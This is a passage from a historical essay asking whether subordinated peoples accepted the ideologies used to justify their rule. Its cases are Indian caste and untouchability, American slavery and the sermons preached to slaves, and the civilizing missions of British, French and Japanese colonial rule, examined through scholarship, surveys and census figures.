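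Some low castes tell unflattering stories about themselves. *Is There Still Untouchability in India?* (Deliège, 2002) records one from the Valaiyar, a caste of hunters who rank close to the Pallar. When Shiva handed out sacred ashes as a blessing, other people brought pots or held out their hands, but the Valaiyar foolishly came with a net. Deliège suspected that they were repeating an upper-caste stereotype, which would still mean that some of them had adopted it.

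By 1997 Deliège had also revised his view of the two brothers. He accepted the observation of Mosse, who had collected the version with the temple priest, that the storytellers never ask why handling a dead cow should degrade anyone and complain only that the wrong brother ended up doing it. It is uncertain how old this attitude is. Deliège believed that the myth predated British rule because a colonial ethnographer published it in 1909, but by then the British had governed the region for about a century. Some of the villagers had never heard the story.

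### Land, debt and force

Untouchables who thought their position undeserved still depended for their living on the upper castes, who owned most of the land. In many places custom barred untouchables from owning any. Landowners often advanced grain or money for a wedding or an illness and took labour in repayment, and a son could inherit his father's debt. In the eighteenth century people in Chingleput, the district that includes Endavur, bought and sold untouchables. When Moffatt arrived, 43 per cent of Endavur's untouchables owned some land, but they still worked for the dominant landowning caste, and he acknowledged that this caste had ultimate control over their behaviour.

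In *The Pariah Problem* (2014), a study of the Madras Presidency from 1890 to 1920, the historian Rupa Viswanath argues that caste there was a way of controlling labour and that the subjection of Dalits was a kind of slavery. In 1892 J. H. A. Tremenheere, the British official in charge of Chingleput district, also called the system slavery and reported that landowners were using illegal methods to stop Dalits from acquiring land. Officials had usually described the system as a gentle form of servitude, and they came to treat untouchability as a religious custom in which a neutral government should not interfere. This benefited the landowners, because they kept their workers.

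According to Viswanath, the belief that caste was essentially religious protected landlords whether or not Dalits shared it, because the officials who could have helped Dalits believed it. She also found that Dalits sought out Christian missionaries and asked to convert, which she interprets as a search for powerful allies. Her sources are mostly the papers of officials and missionaries, which are better evidence of what Dalits asked for than of what they privately believed, but the Dalits who petitioned and changed religion to escape their landlords had not resigned themselves to their fate.

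Upper castes also used violence against people who broke the rules. Deliège retells a 1991 *Time* magazine report about a fifteen-year-old girl of the Jat farming caste in Uttar Pradesh who ran away with a young untouchable man. The village elders had the couple killed, along with a friend who had helped them. The headman told the police that otherwise nobody would have married the village's Jat girls. In the late 1970s the authorities recorded 6,000 to 9,000 violent incidents against untouchables a year. In many attacks the victims were richer than their attackers, as one would expect if the attacks were meant to punish untouchables for rising. Such violence would have been largely unnecessary if untouchables had believed they belonged at the bottom.

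### What surveys show

Surveys have not yet shown whether the lower castes believe in karma or caste less than the upper castes do. In *Ideological Support for the Indian Caste System*, Cotterill, Sidanius and colleagues (2014) asked 385 students about karma and caste to test whether one belief helped to justify the other. Jogdand, Khan and Mishra (2016) point out in *Understanding the Persistence of Caste* that the study did not compare the answers of different castes. Even a strong link between the two beliefs would not show whether Dalits held either. Jogdand and colleagues also cite research finding that ideological belief has become less important among the lower castes and that violence does more than belief to preserve the old order. If so, belief may once have mattered more than it did when Deliège and his colleagues did their fieldwork.

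The Pew Research Center interviewed nearly 30,000 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020. Some 77 per cent of Hindus said they believed in karma, but only 40 per cent believed in reincarnation, without which karma cannot explain why someone is born untouchable. Of all respondents, 64 per cent thought it very important to stop women in their community from marrying into another caste. Three in ten respondents belonged to the General Category, which includes the upper castes. Even if all of them agreed, so did nearly half of the other respondents. This shows strong support for keeping castes apart, but people can want that without accepting a low rank for themselves.

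Caste may also affect people in ways they would not report in an interview. In *Religion Insulates Ingroup Evaluations* (2014), Yarrow Dunham and colleagues tested schoolchildren's quick, unreflective associations. Both higher- and lower-caste Hindu children favoured the high castes, whereas Muslim children favoured their own religious group. These tests may only measure which groups children know that others admire, but they make it harder to assume that people who resent their position are wholly unaffected by it.

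### Ambedkar and open refusal

B. R. Ambedkar (1891–1956), a lawyer from the untouchable Mahar caste of western India, was the chief architect of the Indian constitution. He wanted to abolish caste, whereas Gandhi hoped to end untouchability by appealing to the conscience of Hindus. Jogdand and colleagues cite Ambedkar's observation that caste divides labourers as well as labour. Under what he called graded inequality, each caste resents those above it but would lose its own superiority over others if the ranking disappeared. The attitude that Deliège described can therefore help to preserve caste. In the Tanjore district, for example, upper-caste farm labourers refused to unite with untouchables who did the same work.

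In the 1920s the Bombay legislature resolved to open public water sources to untouchables, and the town of Mahad agreed to open its reservoir, but upper-caste residents still kept them away. On 20 March 1927 Ambedkar led a large crowd to the reservoir and drank from it. After a rumour spread that the marchers would enter a temple next, upper-caste men attacked them, and Brahmins later purified the water with cow dung, cow urine, milk and curds. Ambedkar's followers returned in December. A court order kept them from the water, but they burned the *Manusmriti*, an ancient law book that sets out the ranks and duties of the castes. Ten years later the Bombay High Court upheld untouchables' right to use the reservoir.

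The marchers had the legislature's support, so their protest does not show that earlier generations had consented. Those generations may have felt the same way but had less protection. Burning the book went further than demanding access to water, because it attacked the caste ranking itself.

Ambedkar announced in 1935 that he had been born a Hindu but would not die one. On 14 October 1956, in Nagpur, he became a Buddhist and then led several hundred thousand followers in vows that rejected the Hindu gods and affirmed human equality. He died less than two months later. The census counted about 180,000 Buddhists in India in 1951 and more than 3.2 million in 1961. Material gain poorly explains the movement, because converts gave up their claim to central government jobs reserved for Scheduled Castes. The government did not extend those reservations to Buddhists until 1990. Some people may have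 followed their caste, since most converts were Mahars and the neighbouring untouchable castes largely stayed Hindu.

The constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, and the ritual rules have since weakened in many places. In the village of Alangkulam in the early 1990s, Deliège saw Pallar and Valaiyar eat together and draw water from the same source, but each caste backed its own candidates in local elections. Mosse finds that caste still works as a network through which people get jobs and business and keep others out. *Caste and Careers* (Pradeep and Goli, 2025), which uses a recent survey of three generations in Uttar Pradesh, found modest upward mobility among Dalits, but the gap in occupations between upper-caste Hindus and other groups had stayed the same or widened.

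## Slavery in the American South

In 1860 almost four million people in the southern United States were slaves, about a third of the population of the slave states. Unlike Indian landlords, who had inherited an ancient doctrine of caste, American slaveholders had to assemble their own justification within a few generations, and by the 1830s they were doing so under attack from abolitionists. Slaveholders wrote in letters and diaries about how loyal they thought their slaves were. The Civil War, which began in 1861, brought the Union army within reach of many slaves, and their response is rare evidence of whether their owners were right.

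### Teaching obedience

Charles Colcock Jones, a Presbyterian minister who owned plantations in Liberty County, Georgia, spent much of his career urging other owners to have their slaves taught Christianity. Many owners feared that this would encourage rebellion, but Jones argued in *The Religious Instruction of the Negroes in the United States* (1842, reproduced by Documenting the American South) that it would make them safer. He wrote that a converted servant would leave "the ordering of his lot" to God and work just as faithfully when his master wasn't watching. He thought white ministers could also detect plots more easily, since slaves grew attached to them and tended to confide in them. Jones calculated that ten planters could hire a missionary for fifty dollars a year each, and they would control everything he did.

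Jones also wrote *A Catechism, of Scripture Doctrine and Practice*, which he copyrighted in 1837 and which went through at least six editions. He meant it partly for teaching slaves orally, because most could not read. Several southern states had made it a crime to teach slaves to read. North Carolina's legislature said in 1830 that reading and writing tended "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds". Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838 and became a leading abolitionist, remembered his master ordering his mistress to stop teaching him because learning "would forever unfit him to be a slave".

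Preachers could choose which parts of the Bible slaves heard from them. They favoured St Paul's commands that servants obey their masters, and his letter to Philemon, in which he sends the runaway Onesimus home. They said less about Moses leading the Hebrews out of slavery in Egypt. William Meade, a bishop in Virginia, published sermons that called masters "God's overseers". The sermons told slaves to bear even an undeserved whipping patiently, because God might be punishing them for an undiscovered fault and, if not, would reward them in heaven.

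Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, quoted these sermons in *Is the System of Religion Which Is Taught the Slave the Gospel?*, a chapter of a later book. She noticed that Jones's catechism threatened a man with hell if he remarried during his wife's lifetime, although an owner could sell either spouse to the other end of the country and order them to find someone new. She also reported a slaveholder's remark that religion had been worth more to him on his plantation than a wagonload of whips.

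Owners liked to speak of "my family, black and white". They described a slave's work as a fair return for food, clothing, guidance and care in old age, and a slave who ran away as an ungrateful child.

### How slaves received the sermons

Early in his mission, Jones preached twice on one Sunday, as Jay Case recounts in *Oh, freedom* (2021). In the morning he told his listeners to give up charms and sorcery, and they took it well. In the afternoon he preached about Onesimus and told them that runaways must go back. One man told him the doctrine was "one-sided", and another said it was not the gospel at all. Half the congregation walked out, and some of the others accused him of preaching to please masters, according to Jones's own account, which Stowe reprinted. He had no reason to invent such a failure. The preacher and the risk of punishment were the same at both services, so his listeners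 were evidently judging the message.

Former slaves remembered similar sermons with contempt. In *The Secret Religion of the Slaves*, the historian Albert Raboteau quotes Lucretia Alexander, whose preacher told slaves not to steal their master's turkeys, chickens or hogs, and said the "same old thing all the time". Afterwards the slaves held their own meetings, where they sang and prayed in whispers. On one Louisiana plantation the speaker knelt and talked into a vessel of water to drown the sound, because owners flogged people for attending. The preaching of Anderson Edwards, a slave in Texas, is a clear example of Scott's hidden transcript. On his master's orders, he told slaves that the obedient would go to heaven, but when no white person could hear, he told them that the Lord would set them free if they kept praying.

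The teaching did persuade some people, at least for a time. In 1825 a Maryland owner sent Josiah Henson, a devout slave in his thirties, to Kentucky in charge of eighteen others. When they stopped at Cincinnati, in the free state of Ohio, Black residents urged them to stay. Henson had given his word and thought running away dishonourable, so he ordered the boat to continue. He later regretted this bitterly. In 1830 he fled to Canada after his owner cheated him over the price of his freedom and tried to have him sold in New Orleans. The story comes from Henson himself and reflects badly on him, which makes it more believable.

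### Elkins, Blassingame and Genovese

*Slave Narratives and the Civil War*, by Woods, explains that for a century after emancipation, historians of slavery relied almost entirely on what white people had written. These documents are full of a character called Sambo, a cheerful, lazy, childlike slave who adored his master. Kenneth Stampp argued in 1956 that Sambo was an act slaves put on. Three years later, Stanley Elkins argued in *Slavery* that Sambo was real and that the cruelty of the system had produced him.

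The historian Stanley Elkins thought that capture, the Atlantic crossing and sale cut Africans off from everything that had given them their identity. The plantation, he argued, was a closed system in which one master controlled food, punishment and praise, until slaves came to see themselves as their master saw them. Elkins compared this with the Nazi concentration camps, where the psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim, a former prisoner, had seen adults become childishly dependent on their guards. Elkins called the docile, childlike slave personality "Sambo" and believed it was largely missing from Latin America, where the Church and the Crown limited a master's power. Digital History's *Historiographical Essay on Slavery* treats much of the later scholarship as a rebuttal of Elkins.

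Scott's exception for thought-reform camps might apply to plantations if they were as closed as those camps, but the whispered prayer meetings suggest they were not. John Blassingame made this case in *The Slave Community* (1972), using former slaves' autobiographies, songs and folktales. He argued that slaves had parents, spouses, friends and preachers in the quarters whose good opinion mattered to them more than the master's. A man could play Sambo in front of the master and stop when he got home. If most slaves had been docile, it would be hard to explain why so many ran away or why planters wrote so much about discipline. Elkins's account of the shock of capture also fits the last decades of slavery badly, because by then almost all slaves had been born in America.

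Blassingame's sources have their own biases. Most of the autobiographers were men who had escaped, many from states near the North, and they often wrote for abolitionist readers. In the 1930s government interviewers recorded the memories of more than two thousand other former slaves, a much more ordinary group. But most had been children under slavery, and many were speaking to white strangers in the segregated South, which gave them reason to be polite about the past. Yet contempt for sermons on obedience appears in both groups' accounts. The *Guide to Religious Content in Slave Narratives*, which covers almost three hundred first-person accounts, notes that many of the narrators rejected the advice to obey.

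Eugene Genovese sought a middle position between the view that slaves submitted completely and the view that they only pretended to. In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974) he applied Gramsci's idea of hegemony to the language of family, which he called paternalism. He wrote that masters and slaves both accepted it, "but with radically different interpretations" (reprinted in Civil War Memory's *Genovese In The Classroom*, 2006). Masters saw labour as repayment for their protection, while slaves concluded that masters owed them something too. Slaves who had been allowed garden plots, free Sundays and a Christmas holiday came to regard these as rights, and might work slowly or hide in the woods if an overseer withdrew them. The Qing crowds who demanded state grain appealed to their rulers' professed duties in much the same way.

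Genovese thought these gains also harmed slaves, because someone who fights a bad overseer is treating slavery as a local quarrel. He argued that even burning a barn or killing a master could strengthen the system as a whole. This part of his argument is less convincing, since people can hold a master to his promises because it works, without thinking he has any right to own them. Johnson, in *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five* (2001), adds that small acts of defiance taught slaves whom they could trust with a plan that might get them killed.

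### The force behind the family

Genovese wanted to know why slaves in the United States revolted less than those in the Caribbean and South America. Johnson thinks the balance of force is enough to explain the difference. Southern slaves faced many more whites than slaves there did, lived in smaller and more scattered groups, and were surrounded by a vast country whose constitution provided for putting down insurrections. Those who did rebel, such as Nat Turner and his followers in Virginia in 1831, faced militias and vigilantes who killed Black people uninvolved in the revolt.

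Patrols of white men rode the roads at night, searched cabins and whipped slaves caught without a pass. Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana cotton planter, recorded about 160 whippings in roughly two years. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman averaged this over the roughly 120 slaves in his labour force and got 0.7 whippings per person a year. The historian Herbert Gutman replied that the same record also meant a whipping every four or five days, so nobody on the plantation could forget the threat.

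Some owners preferred to threaten sale. One boasted in an 1838 letter, which Johnson quotes, that he governed "without the whip" by telling his slaves he would sell them if they misbehaved. Such threats were credible. Between 1790 and 1860, traders and migrating owners took about a million people from the older slave states to the cotton and sugar lands further south and west. Jones had pledged never to break up a nuclear family, but according to Case he sold one to buyers in New Orleans, permanently separating parents from their adult children.

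In a published opinion of 1829, the North Carolina judge Thomas Ruffin, who owned slaves himself, rejected the comparison of slavery to a family. John Mann had hired a slave called Lydia and shot her when she ran from a whipping. Ruffin overturned his conviction for assault. A father governs his son to prepare him for freedom, Ruffin wrote, but a master governs for his own profit, and no moral teaching could convince a slave that he ought to work for someone else's benefit. He thought such obedience came only from "uncontrolled authority over the body", which meant that teaching like Jones's could not produce it.

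### Flight to the Union army

The Confederate army had put three slaves to work on its defences in Virginia. In May 1861 they rowed to Fort Monroe, which the Union still held. The commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, arguing that they were enemy property. Hundreds more soon followed, although some other Union officers were still sending fugitives back.

By the end of the Civil War, around half a million slaves, roughly one in eight, had come within Union lines. This estimate includes people who stayed where they were while the army advanced past them. In 1861, for example, planters fled the Sea Islands of South Carolina, and about ten thousand slaves remained, many of them refusing orders to leave with their owners. About 179,000 Black men served in the Union army and some 18,000 in the navy. Around 140,000 of the soldiers came from slave states, and most of these had been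 slaves.

Flight may show only that people had an opportunity to leave. The army offered food, wages and protection as well as freedom, and some recruiters took men at gunpoint. People who went to Union lines in 1863 may also have thought differently ten years earlier. But if opportunity explains why slaves left during the war, the lack of it is a good explanation of why they had stayed before. The 1850 census counted only about a thousand slaves, or one in three thousand, who had escaped during the previous year and were still missing. By 1862 the sermons had not changed, but safety was much closer. Someone who sincerely believed that God had placed him under his master would still have had a reason to stay.

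Kentucky was a slave state that remained in the Union, so the Emancipation Proclamation did not apply there. From 1864 a slave could become free by enlisting, though his owner might take revenge on his wife and children. More than half of the state's Black men of military age joined the army.

The behavior of the seven in eight slaves who never reached Union lines is harder to interpret. Many lived hundreds of miles from the nearest Union soldier or had small children or elderly parents to care for, and some owners marched their slaves to Texas to keep them out of reach. Some slaves hid their owners' silver from Union troops or nursed a wounded master. They may have cared about their owners without thinking that slavery was right, and many of them left after the war.

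### Who was deceived

According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Confederate officials insisted that virtually all slaves were contented and loyal. On 13 May 1862 the white officers of the *Planter*, a Confederate steamer in Charleston harbour, went ashore for the night, leaving the slave crew aboard. Robert Smalls, who steered the ship, put on the captain's straw hat and picked up his family and several others. He gave the correct whistle signal as he took the ship past Fort Sumter, and surrendered it to the Union navy.

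Owners wrote about such departures with shock. Louis Manigault, a rice planter on the Savannah River, complained that "those we esteemed the most have been the first to desert us". Jones called the fugitives from his own county traitors who might lead an enemy into one's bedroom. In June 1865 another planter, Augustin Taveau, admitted in a New York newspaper that he had believed slaves to be "content, happy, and attached to their masters". He asked why, if that was so, they had deserted their masters for an enemy they did not know.

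Owners had been warned that their slaves might be deceiving them. One of the sermons that Meade published, which LitRes' *Slavery and the Constitution* reproduces, told slaves, "You may easily deceive your owners", and threatened them with God, who was harder to fool. Civil War Memory's *George L. Wood On Slaves and Slaveowners* (2006) reprints a story about a Mr R., whose neighbour told him that his trusted servant John was planning to run away. Mr R. was furious at the suggestion that a man he had raised from infancy could be so ungrateful. A slave who told an owner like this the truth risked a whipping or sale, so the owner seldom heard it. But slaves had to learn what their masters really thought, because a mistake could be dangerous.

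There is strong evidence that many owners misjudged particular people they thought they knew well, since the owners admitted it themselves and were embarrassed by it. The evidence is weaker for slaveholders as a class, because an owner was more likely to write about the departure of a favourite than of a field hand he had never trusted. Favourites also often had the best chances to leave because they travelled and heard the news. Johnson suspects that much paternalist talk was a pose for other slaveholders. Genovese and Fox-Genovese (2011), in *Fatal Self-Deception*, treat it as something slaveholders had persuaded themselves to believe.

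Slaveholders' precautions suggest that they were never entirely sure the people they enslaved had accepted slavery. In October 1862, though the Confederacy was short of soldiers, its congress exempted one white man from the draft on each plantation with twenty or more slaves, to police them. Mary Chesnut, a planter's wife, was in Charleston when the war began and watched the servants work as if they could not hear the guns firing on Fort Sumter. She wondered in her diary whether they were "stolidly stupid" or "wiser than we are" and biding their time.

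## Colonial civilizing missions

Judge Ruffin had contrasted the master, who governs for profit, with the father, who prepares his son for freedom. Europeans who ruled colonies in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries usually claimed to govern like the father. They said conquered peoples were backward, would improve under foreign rule, and ought to obey until they were ready for something better. Historians call this claim the civilizing mission. Unlike karma or divine right, it implied that subordination would one day end, but only the rulers could judge when their subjects were ready.

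Colonial governments pursued the civilizing mission through schools, new law codes and the ruler's language, often with help from Christian missionaries. Because this cost money, most governments taught only a few people and hoped they would influence the rest.

### Macaulay's interpreters

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British politician and historian, went to India in 1834 to join the council that governed it. The government had a fund for educating Indians, and half of its education committee wanted to spend it on teaching Arabic and Sanskrit. Macaulay argued for English in a minute of February 1835, extracts of which were published as *On Empire and Education*. He admitted he knew neither Arabic nor Sanskrit, but he thought "a single shelf of a good European library" was worth all the literature of India and Arabia. He also conceded that the government could not afford to teach everyone,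 so he wanted it to train a class of interpreters, "Indian in blood and colour, but English in taste", who would pass on European knowledge in Indian languages. The governor-general, William Bentinck, took his side.

Macaulay knew that this might weaken British rule. In a speech to Parliament in 1833 he had asked whether Britain could give Indians knowledge "without awakening ambition". In a longer extract quoted in *Lord Macaulay* (Thirumalai, 2003), he said that Indians might some day demand European institutions, and that this would be "the proudest day in English history". He also argued that an independent India that bought British cloth and cutlery would be worth more to Britain than a poor and ignorant dependency. For the time being, though, he thought India should have "a firm and impartial despotism".

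Few Indians ever received the English education Macaulay proposed. In the 1911 census, about 6 per cent of the population could read and write in any language, and about one person in two hundred could in English. Missionaries also made few converts. Christians were about 1 per cent of the population in 1901, and some of them belonged to churches much older than British rule. In 1836 Macaulay had assured his father that English education would leave no idolaters among the respectable classes of Bengal within thirty years, but educated Bengalis mostly stayed Hindu, and some used what they had learned to reform or defend their religion.

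Most Indians had little direct contact with British arguments for British rule, so those arguments can hardly explain why they put up with it.

### A thousand officials

Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, which supplied nearly all senior administrators, had about a thousand members, almost all British. They governed some 230 million people, or about 230,000 for each official. The army was much larger but mostly Indian, with about 45,000 British troops and more than 230,000 Indians in 1857.

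In 1857 much of the Bengal army mutinied. The soldiers had heard that their new cartridges were greased with beef and pork fat, and many suspected the government of planning to make them Christians. The British needed other Indian troops, especially from Punjab, to defeat the mutineers. Afterwards they no longer trusted Indian soldiers without a British garrison, so they kept about one British soldier for every two Indians and put nearly all the artillery in British hands. They had also found that trying to improve people could provoke a revolt, and Queen Victoria issued a proclamation disclaiming any wish to impose Christian beliefs on her Indian subjects.

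In 1972, the historian Ronald Robinson published an explanation of how so few Europeans had managed to rule so many people. As Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues explain in *Cooperation and Empire*, he argued that empires depended on local collaborators from beginning to end. A prince, landlord or chief delivered taxes, recruits and peace, and the colonial government gave him protection, office or a share of the proceeds. The Nizam of Hyderabad, for example, cooperated with the British on condition that they lent him troops to use against his Indian rivals. If officials demanded too much, a collaborator could lose his standing among his own people and become useless to the government. Robinson thought colonial rule ended when nationalists had won over too many of the people it relied on.

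People could collaborate with colonial rulers without believing in the civilizing mission. Ghulam Husain Khan had, in Hume's terms, an opinion of interest but not an opinion of right. He came from a family that had served the rulers of Bengal, and he offered his services to the British in the 1770s. But he also described how misgovernment and corruption by East India Company officials were draining Bengal's wealth, and he doubted that the British would ever understand the country.

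Bührer and colleagues think Robinson paid too much attention to elites and drew too sharp a line between colonizers and colonized. They generally prefer the word "cooperation", because "collaboration" reminds many readers of the Nazi occupation of Europe, but they admit that the milder word can hide exploitation. When cooperation failed, colonial governments usually tried to enforce it with violence. Officials also liked to collect statements of consent from local leaders but often obtained them by coercion, so these statements are poor evidence of what the leaders thought.

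### Dominance without hegemony

Robinson's bargains explain how the British could govern India without convincing most Indians. The historian Ranajit Guha argued in *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997) that the British never convinced them. He led the Subaltern Studies group, which set out to write Indian history from the perspective of peasants and other subordinate people.

In *Struggles for Hegemony have not Ceased*, Chatterjee (2022) describes Guha's view that rulers everywhere combine coercion and persuasion, and their subjects combine collaboration and resistance, in varying proportions. Guha defined hegemony, a term he took from Gramsci, as dominance in which persuasion outweighs coercion. He thought coercion outweighed persuasion in British India. He included in this coercion the actions of magistrates and policemen, and also those of landlords who took unpaid labour and caste councils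 that punished offenders.

In Guha's account, each element of British power drew on both a British idea and an Indian one. The British combined their idea of order with *danda*, the ruler's right to punish, and their talk of improvement with an Indian belief that the rich hold their wealth in trust for society. A peasant might obey because of the law or out of *bhakti*, devotion to a superior, and might protest by appealing to legal rights or to religious ideas of injustice.

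The main reply to Guha disputes his account of Europe. Guha had contrasted India with England and France, where he thought a rising capitalist class had overthrown the old order in the revolutions of the 1640s and 1789 and could speak for the whole nation. Chibber (2014), in *Subaltern Studies Revisited*, argues that this never happened. In his view, European capitalists were no keener than Indian ones to bring ordinary people into politics, so India did not fall short of a European standard. Chatterjee had defended Guha by saying that Guha made no claims about those revolutions, but Chibber quotes several passages in which he did.

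Chibber's argument is stronger than Guha's, but it doesn't show that the Raj relied any more on consent than Guha thought. If Chibber is right, European governments also ruled with less consent than Guha supposed. A bigger problem for Guha is that nobody has a common measure for persuasion and coercion. A small garrison might mean that people accepted British rule, that they remembered how the British had punished the rebels of 1857, or that their landlords kept order.

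### French West Africa

French republicans had a special difficulty with empire because they believed in the rights of man. In *A Mission to Civilize*, Conklin (1997) studied how the governors-general of French West Africa dealt with this difficulty between 1895 and 1930. She argues that the *mission civilisatrice*, the French version of the doctrine, both shaped what they did and hid the contradiction from them. In the early years, the governors-general saw themselves as repeating the French Revolution in Africa. According to Watson's (2000) review of the book, they wanted to get rid of slavery, "feudal" chiefs, customary law and African languages.

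The French abolished slavery in West Africa on paper in 1905. By one estimate, half the people of Guinea and about a third of those in Senegal had been slaves a few years earlier. Officials were reluctant to enforce the change because slaves carried their baggage and built their roads.

In 1915 and 1916, attempts to conscript Africans for the First World War set off revolts, and the government sought help from the chiefs it had been trying to weaken. By the 1920s officials were defending chiefs as part of African tradition and forced labour as a way to teach Africans to work. The French, like the British after 1857, cut back their plans to remake their subjects when they needed those subjects to stay quiet.

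In the late 1930s, French West Africa had about 70,000 pupils in a population of some 15 million, and fewer than one child in twenty went to school. Becker (2024) finds that between the wars, governments in British and French Africa spent on average about 13 per cent of their budgets on health and education together. Huillery calculates in *The Black Man's Burden* that France supplied only about 2 per cent of French West Africa's revenue, and that the salaries of French officials used up a disproportionate share of the taxes Africans paid.

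From 1912 every healthy adult man in French West Africa also owed a number of days of unpaid work each year, mostly on roads and telegraph lines. Europeans and a few Africans whom the French considered "evolved" could pay a fee instead. Chiefs recruited most of the workers. They received a salary or a share of the revenue, and risked a fine or dismissal if they delivered too few men.

Van Waijenburg (2015), in *Financing the African Colonial State*, estimated the value of this labour from what it would have cost to hire the same men, using the wages of more than 58,000 unskilled workers in fifteen French colonies. In the earliest years, the labour was in most cases worth far more than all the revenue in the official budget. The estimate assumes that a conscripted man worked as well as a hired one, which is doubtful, but it leaves out the longer-term conscripts who built the railways. On one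 line in French Equatorial Africa, more than 14,000 of about 127,000 recruits died.

The *indigénat*, a set of penalties that applied only to colonial subjects, let French officials punish Africans who resisted. Mann (2009) explains in *What Was the Indigénat?* that a district officer could jail a man on the spot for up to fifteen days, acting as both accuser and judge. In the mid-1930s, more than half of the recorded punishments concerned taxes or forced labour. The 1924 version reduced the list of offences from fifty to twelve, but one of the twelve was any act that weakened respect for French authority, which could mean almost anything.

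In 1932 a man died after a week in detention for "a bad attitude towards paying his taxes". When a government jails people for their attitude, everyone else has a reason to feign goodwill. Conklin's sources show that the idea of a civilizing mission mattered a great deal to French officials. They reveal much less about the Africans it was supposed to benefit, most of whom experienced it as taxation or work in road gangs.

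### Taiwan and Korea

Japan acquired Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910 and ruled both until 1945. Its officials tried much harder than the British or French to reach ordinary people. By 1944 about 71 per cent of school-age Taiwanese children were in primary school, and by 1943 nearly half of Korean children were. In 1937 the colonial government in Korea employed more than 50,000 Japanese for about 22 million Koreans. This figure includes clerks and policemen, so it is not directly comparable with the thousand men of the Indian Civil Service, but the Japanese presence was still far denser.

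Japanese officials had long spoken of assimilation, and after war broke out with China in 1937 they pursued it much harder. They made Koreans recite an oath of loyalty to the emperor and attend Shinto shrines, and schools in Korea stopped teaching Korean. In Taiwan, officials gave privileges to families that spoke Japanese at home.

In 1940 the government in Korea told families to register Japanese-style surnames, and about 80 per cent did so within six months. In Taiwan a family had to apply for permission and show that it spoke Japanese, and by the end of 1943 only about 2 per cent of the population had changed their names. Korean officials and teachers put heavy pressure on families to register, and Koreans dropped the new names when Japanese rule ended, so the higher rate in Korea is weak evidence that Koreans were more eager to become Japanese. Koreans were also less likely to understand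 Japanese. By official counts, less than a quarter could in the early 1940s, compared with more than half of Taiwanese.

Taiwanese later remembered Japanese rule more kindly than Koreans did. Lee Teng-hui, who became Taiwan's president in 1988, said that he had been Japanese until he was twenty-two. In a survey published in 2022 by Japan's representative office in Taiwan, 60 per cent of respondents named Japan as their favourite foreign country. In a 2020 joint survey by the Genron NPO and the East Asia Institute, more than 70 per cent of South Koreans said they had an unfavourable impression of Japan.

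One possible reason the Taiwanese accepted Japanese rule more than Koreans did is that Taiwanese children had more Japanese schooling, and for longer. The two places also had different histories before Japanese rule. Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, with its own dynasty and a strong sense of its own history, while Taiwan was a frontier province that the Qing had ceded to Japan. In March 1919 more than a million Koreans joined protests for independence. Japanese officials counted 553 dead, and a Korean historian counted about 7,500. Few Korean children had attended a Japanese school by then, so ineffective schooling cannot explain why Koreans rejected Japanese rule so early. The Taiwanese had fought the Japanese too, but by the 1920s their best-known political campaign was a series of petitions for an elected assembly under the Japanese constitution.

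Events after 1945 probably mattered as much. Taiwan passed to the Chinese Nationalists, whose troops killed thousands of people, perhaps more than 20,000, when they put down an uprising in 1947. Taiwanese said that the dogs had gone and the pigs had come, meaning that the Japanese, like dogs, had at least guarded the house. Praising the Japanese became a way to criticise the new government, and some of the nostalgia may have reflected discontent with Chiang Kai-shek more than fondness for Japan. South Korea's governments taught children to honour the resistance to Japan and kept most Japanese films and music out of the country until 1998.

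Recent surveys are weak evidence about colonial schooling, because hardly anyone who answers them attended a colonial school. Attitudes can also change too fast for childhood lessons to be the cause. In 2025, for example, the East Asia Institute found that most South Koreans now had a favourable impression of Japan.

### Fanon and Memmi on inferiority

Subjects who rejected colonial rule might still have absorbed the idea that they were inferior. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from the French Caribbean island of Martinique, argued this in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952). Black children there learned at school about "our ancestors, the Gauls", and identified with the white explorer in adventure stories. People who had spent time in France came home pretending not to understand Creole. Fanon thought that many Black people wanted to be white because colonial society had taught them that being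 human meant being white.

Albert Memmi, a Jewish writer from Tunisia, argued in *The Colonizer and the Colonized* (1957) that colonizers called the colonized lazy because this excused low wages. They repeated the charge so widely that the colonized began to wonder whether it was true. In his account, the French rejected those who tried to escape their position by becoming French, which left them only revolt.

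Fanon and Memmi relied on novels, on people they knew and on their own lives, and Fanon also drew on his work as a psychiatrist. This is good evidence that some people felt this way and found it painful. But both men, like many of the people they described, had attended French schools, and most colonial subjects had not. Fanon himself later took a rather different view of Algeria, where he worked during the war of independence, writing in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) that the colonized man is treated as an inferior but is not convinced of his inferiority. Both books may be right about the people they describe. Most people in Martinique had grown up with French schools and French citizenship, while about nine in ten Algerian Muslims could not read when the war began.

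Psychologists have found some support for the idea outside the colonies that Fanon and Memmi knew. In the early 1960s, Graham Vaughan asked children in New Zealand to choose between white and Māori figures, and many Māori children preferred the white ones. About ten years later, after Māori political activism had grown, more of them chose their own group. As with the tests on Indian schoolchildren, the choices may partly reflect which group the children knew others admired. But if they did reflect a sense of inferiority, that feeling could weaken within about a decade.

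### Pupils who quoted their teachers

The educated class was supposed to make colonial rule more secure, but it produced most of the people who ended it. The lawyers, journalists and teachers who founded the Indian National Congress in 1885 had studied in English. At first they asked for things the British had already promised. Queen Victoria's proclamation had said that Indians could hold any office regardless of race, but the government held the entrance examination for the Indian Civil Service only in London. The Congress asked the government to hold one in India as well.

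Dadabhai Naoroji, a former mathematics professor from Bombay who won a seat in the British Parliament in 1892, spent decades calculating how much wealth Britain was taking out of India. The title of his 1901 book, *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India*, accuses the British of breaking their own principles. A British reader could not easily dismiss the accusation without dismissing the principles too. When Ho Chi Minh declared Vietnam independent in 1945, he quoted the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and then listed the ways France had violated it.

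Scott would point out that it is safest to criticise rulers by appealing to the values they profess, whether or not one shares them. Naoroji seems to have shared them, since he praised British education and justice for most of his life and demanded self-government only late in life. For someone like him, belief in what the British taught was a reason to object to how they ruled. Macaulay had hoped that Indians would acquire English opinions, and one of these was that people should not pay taxes to a government they had no part in choosing.

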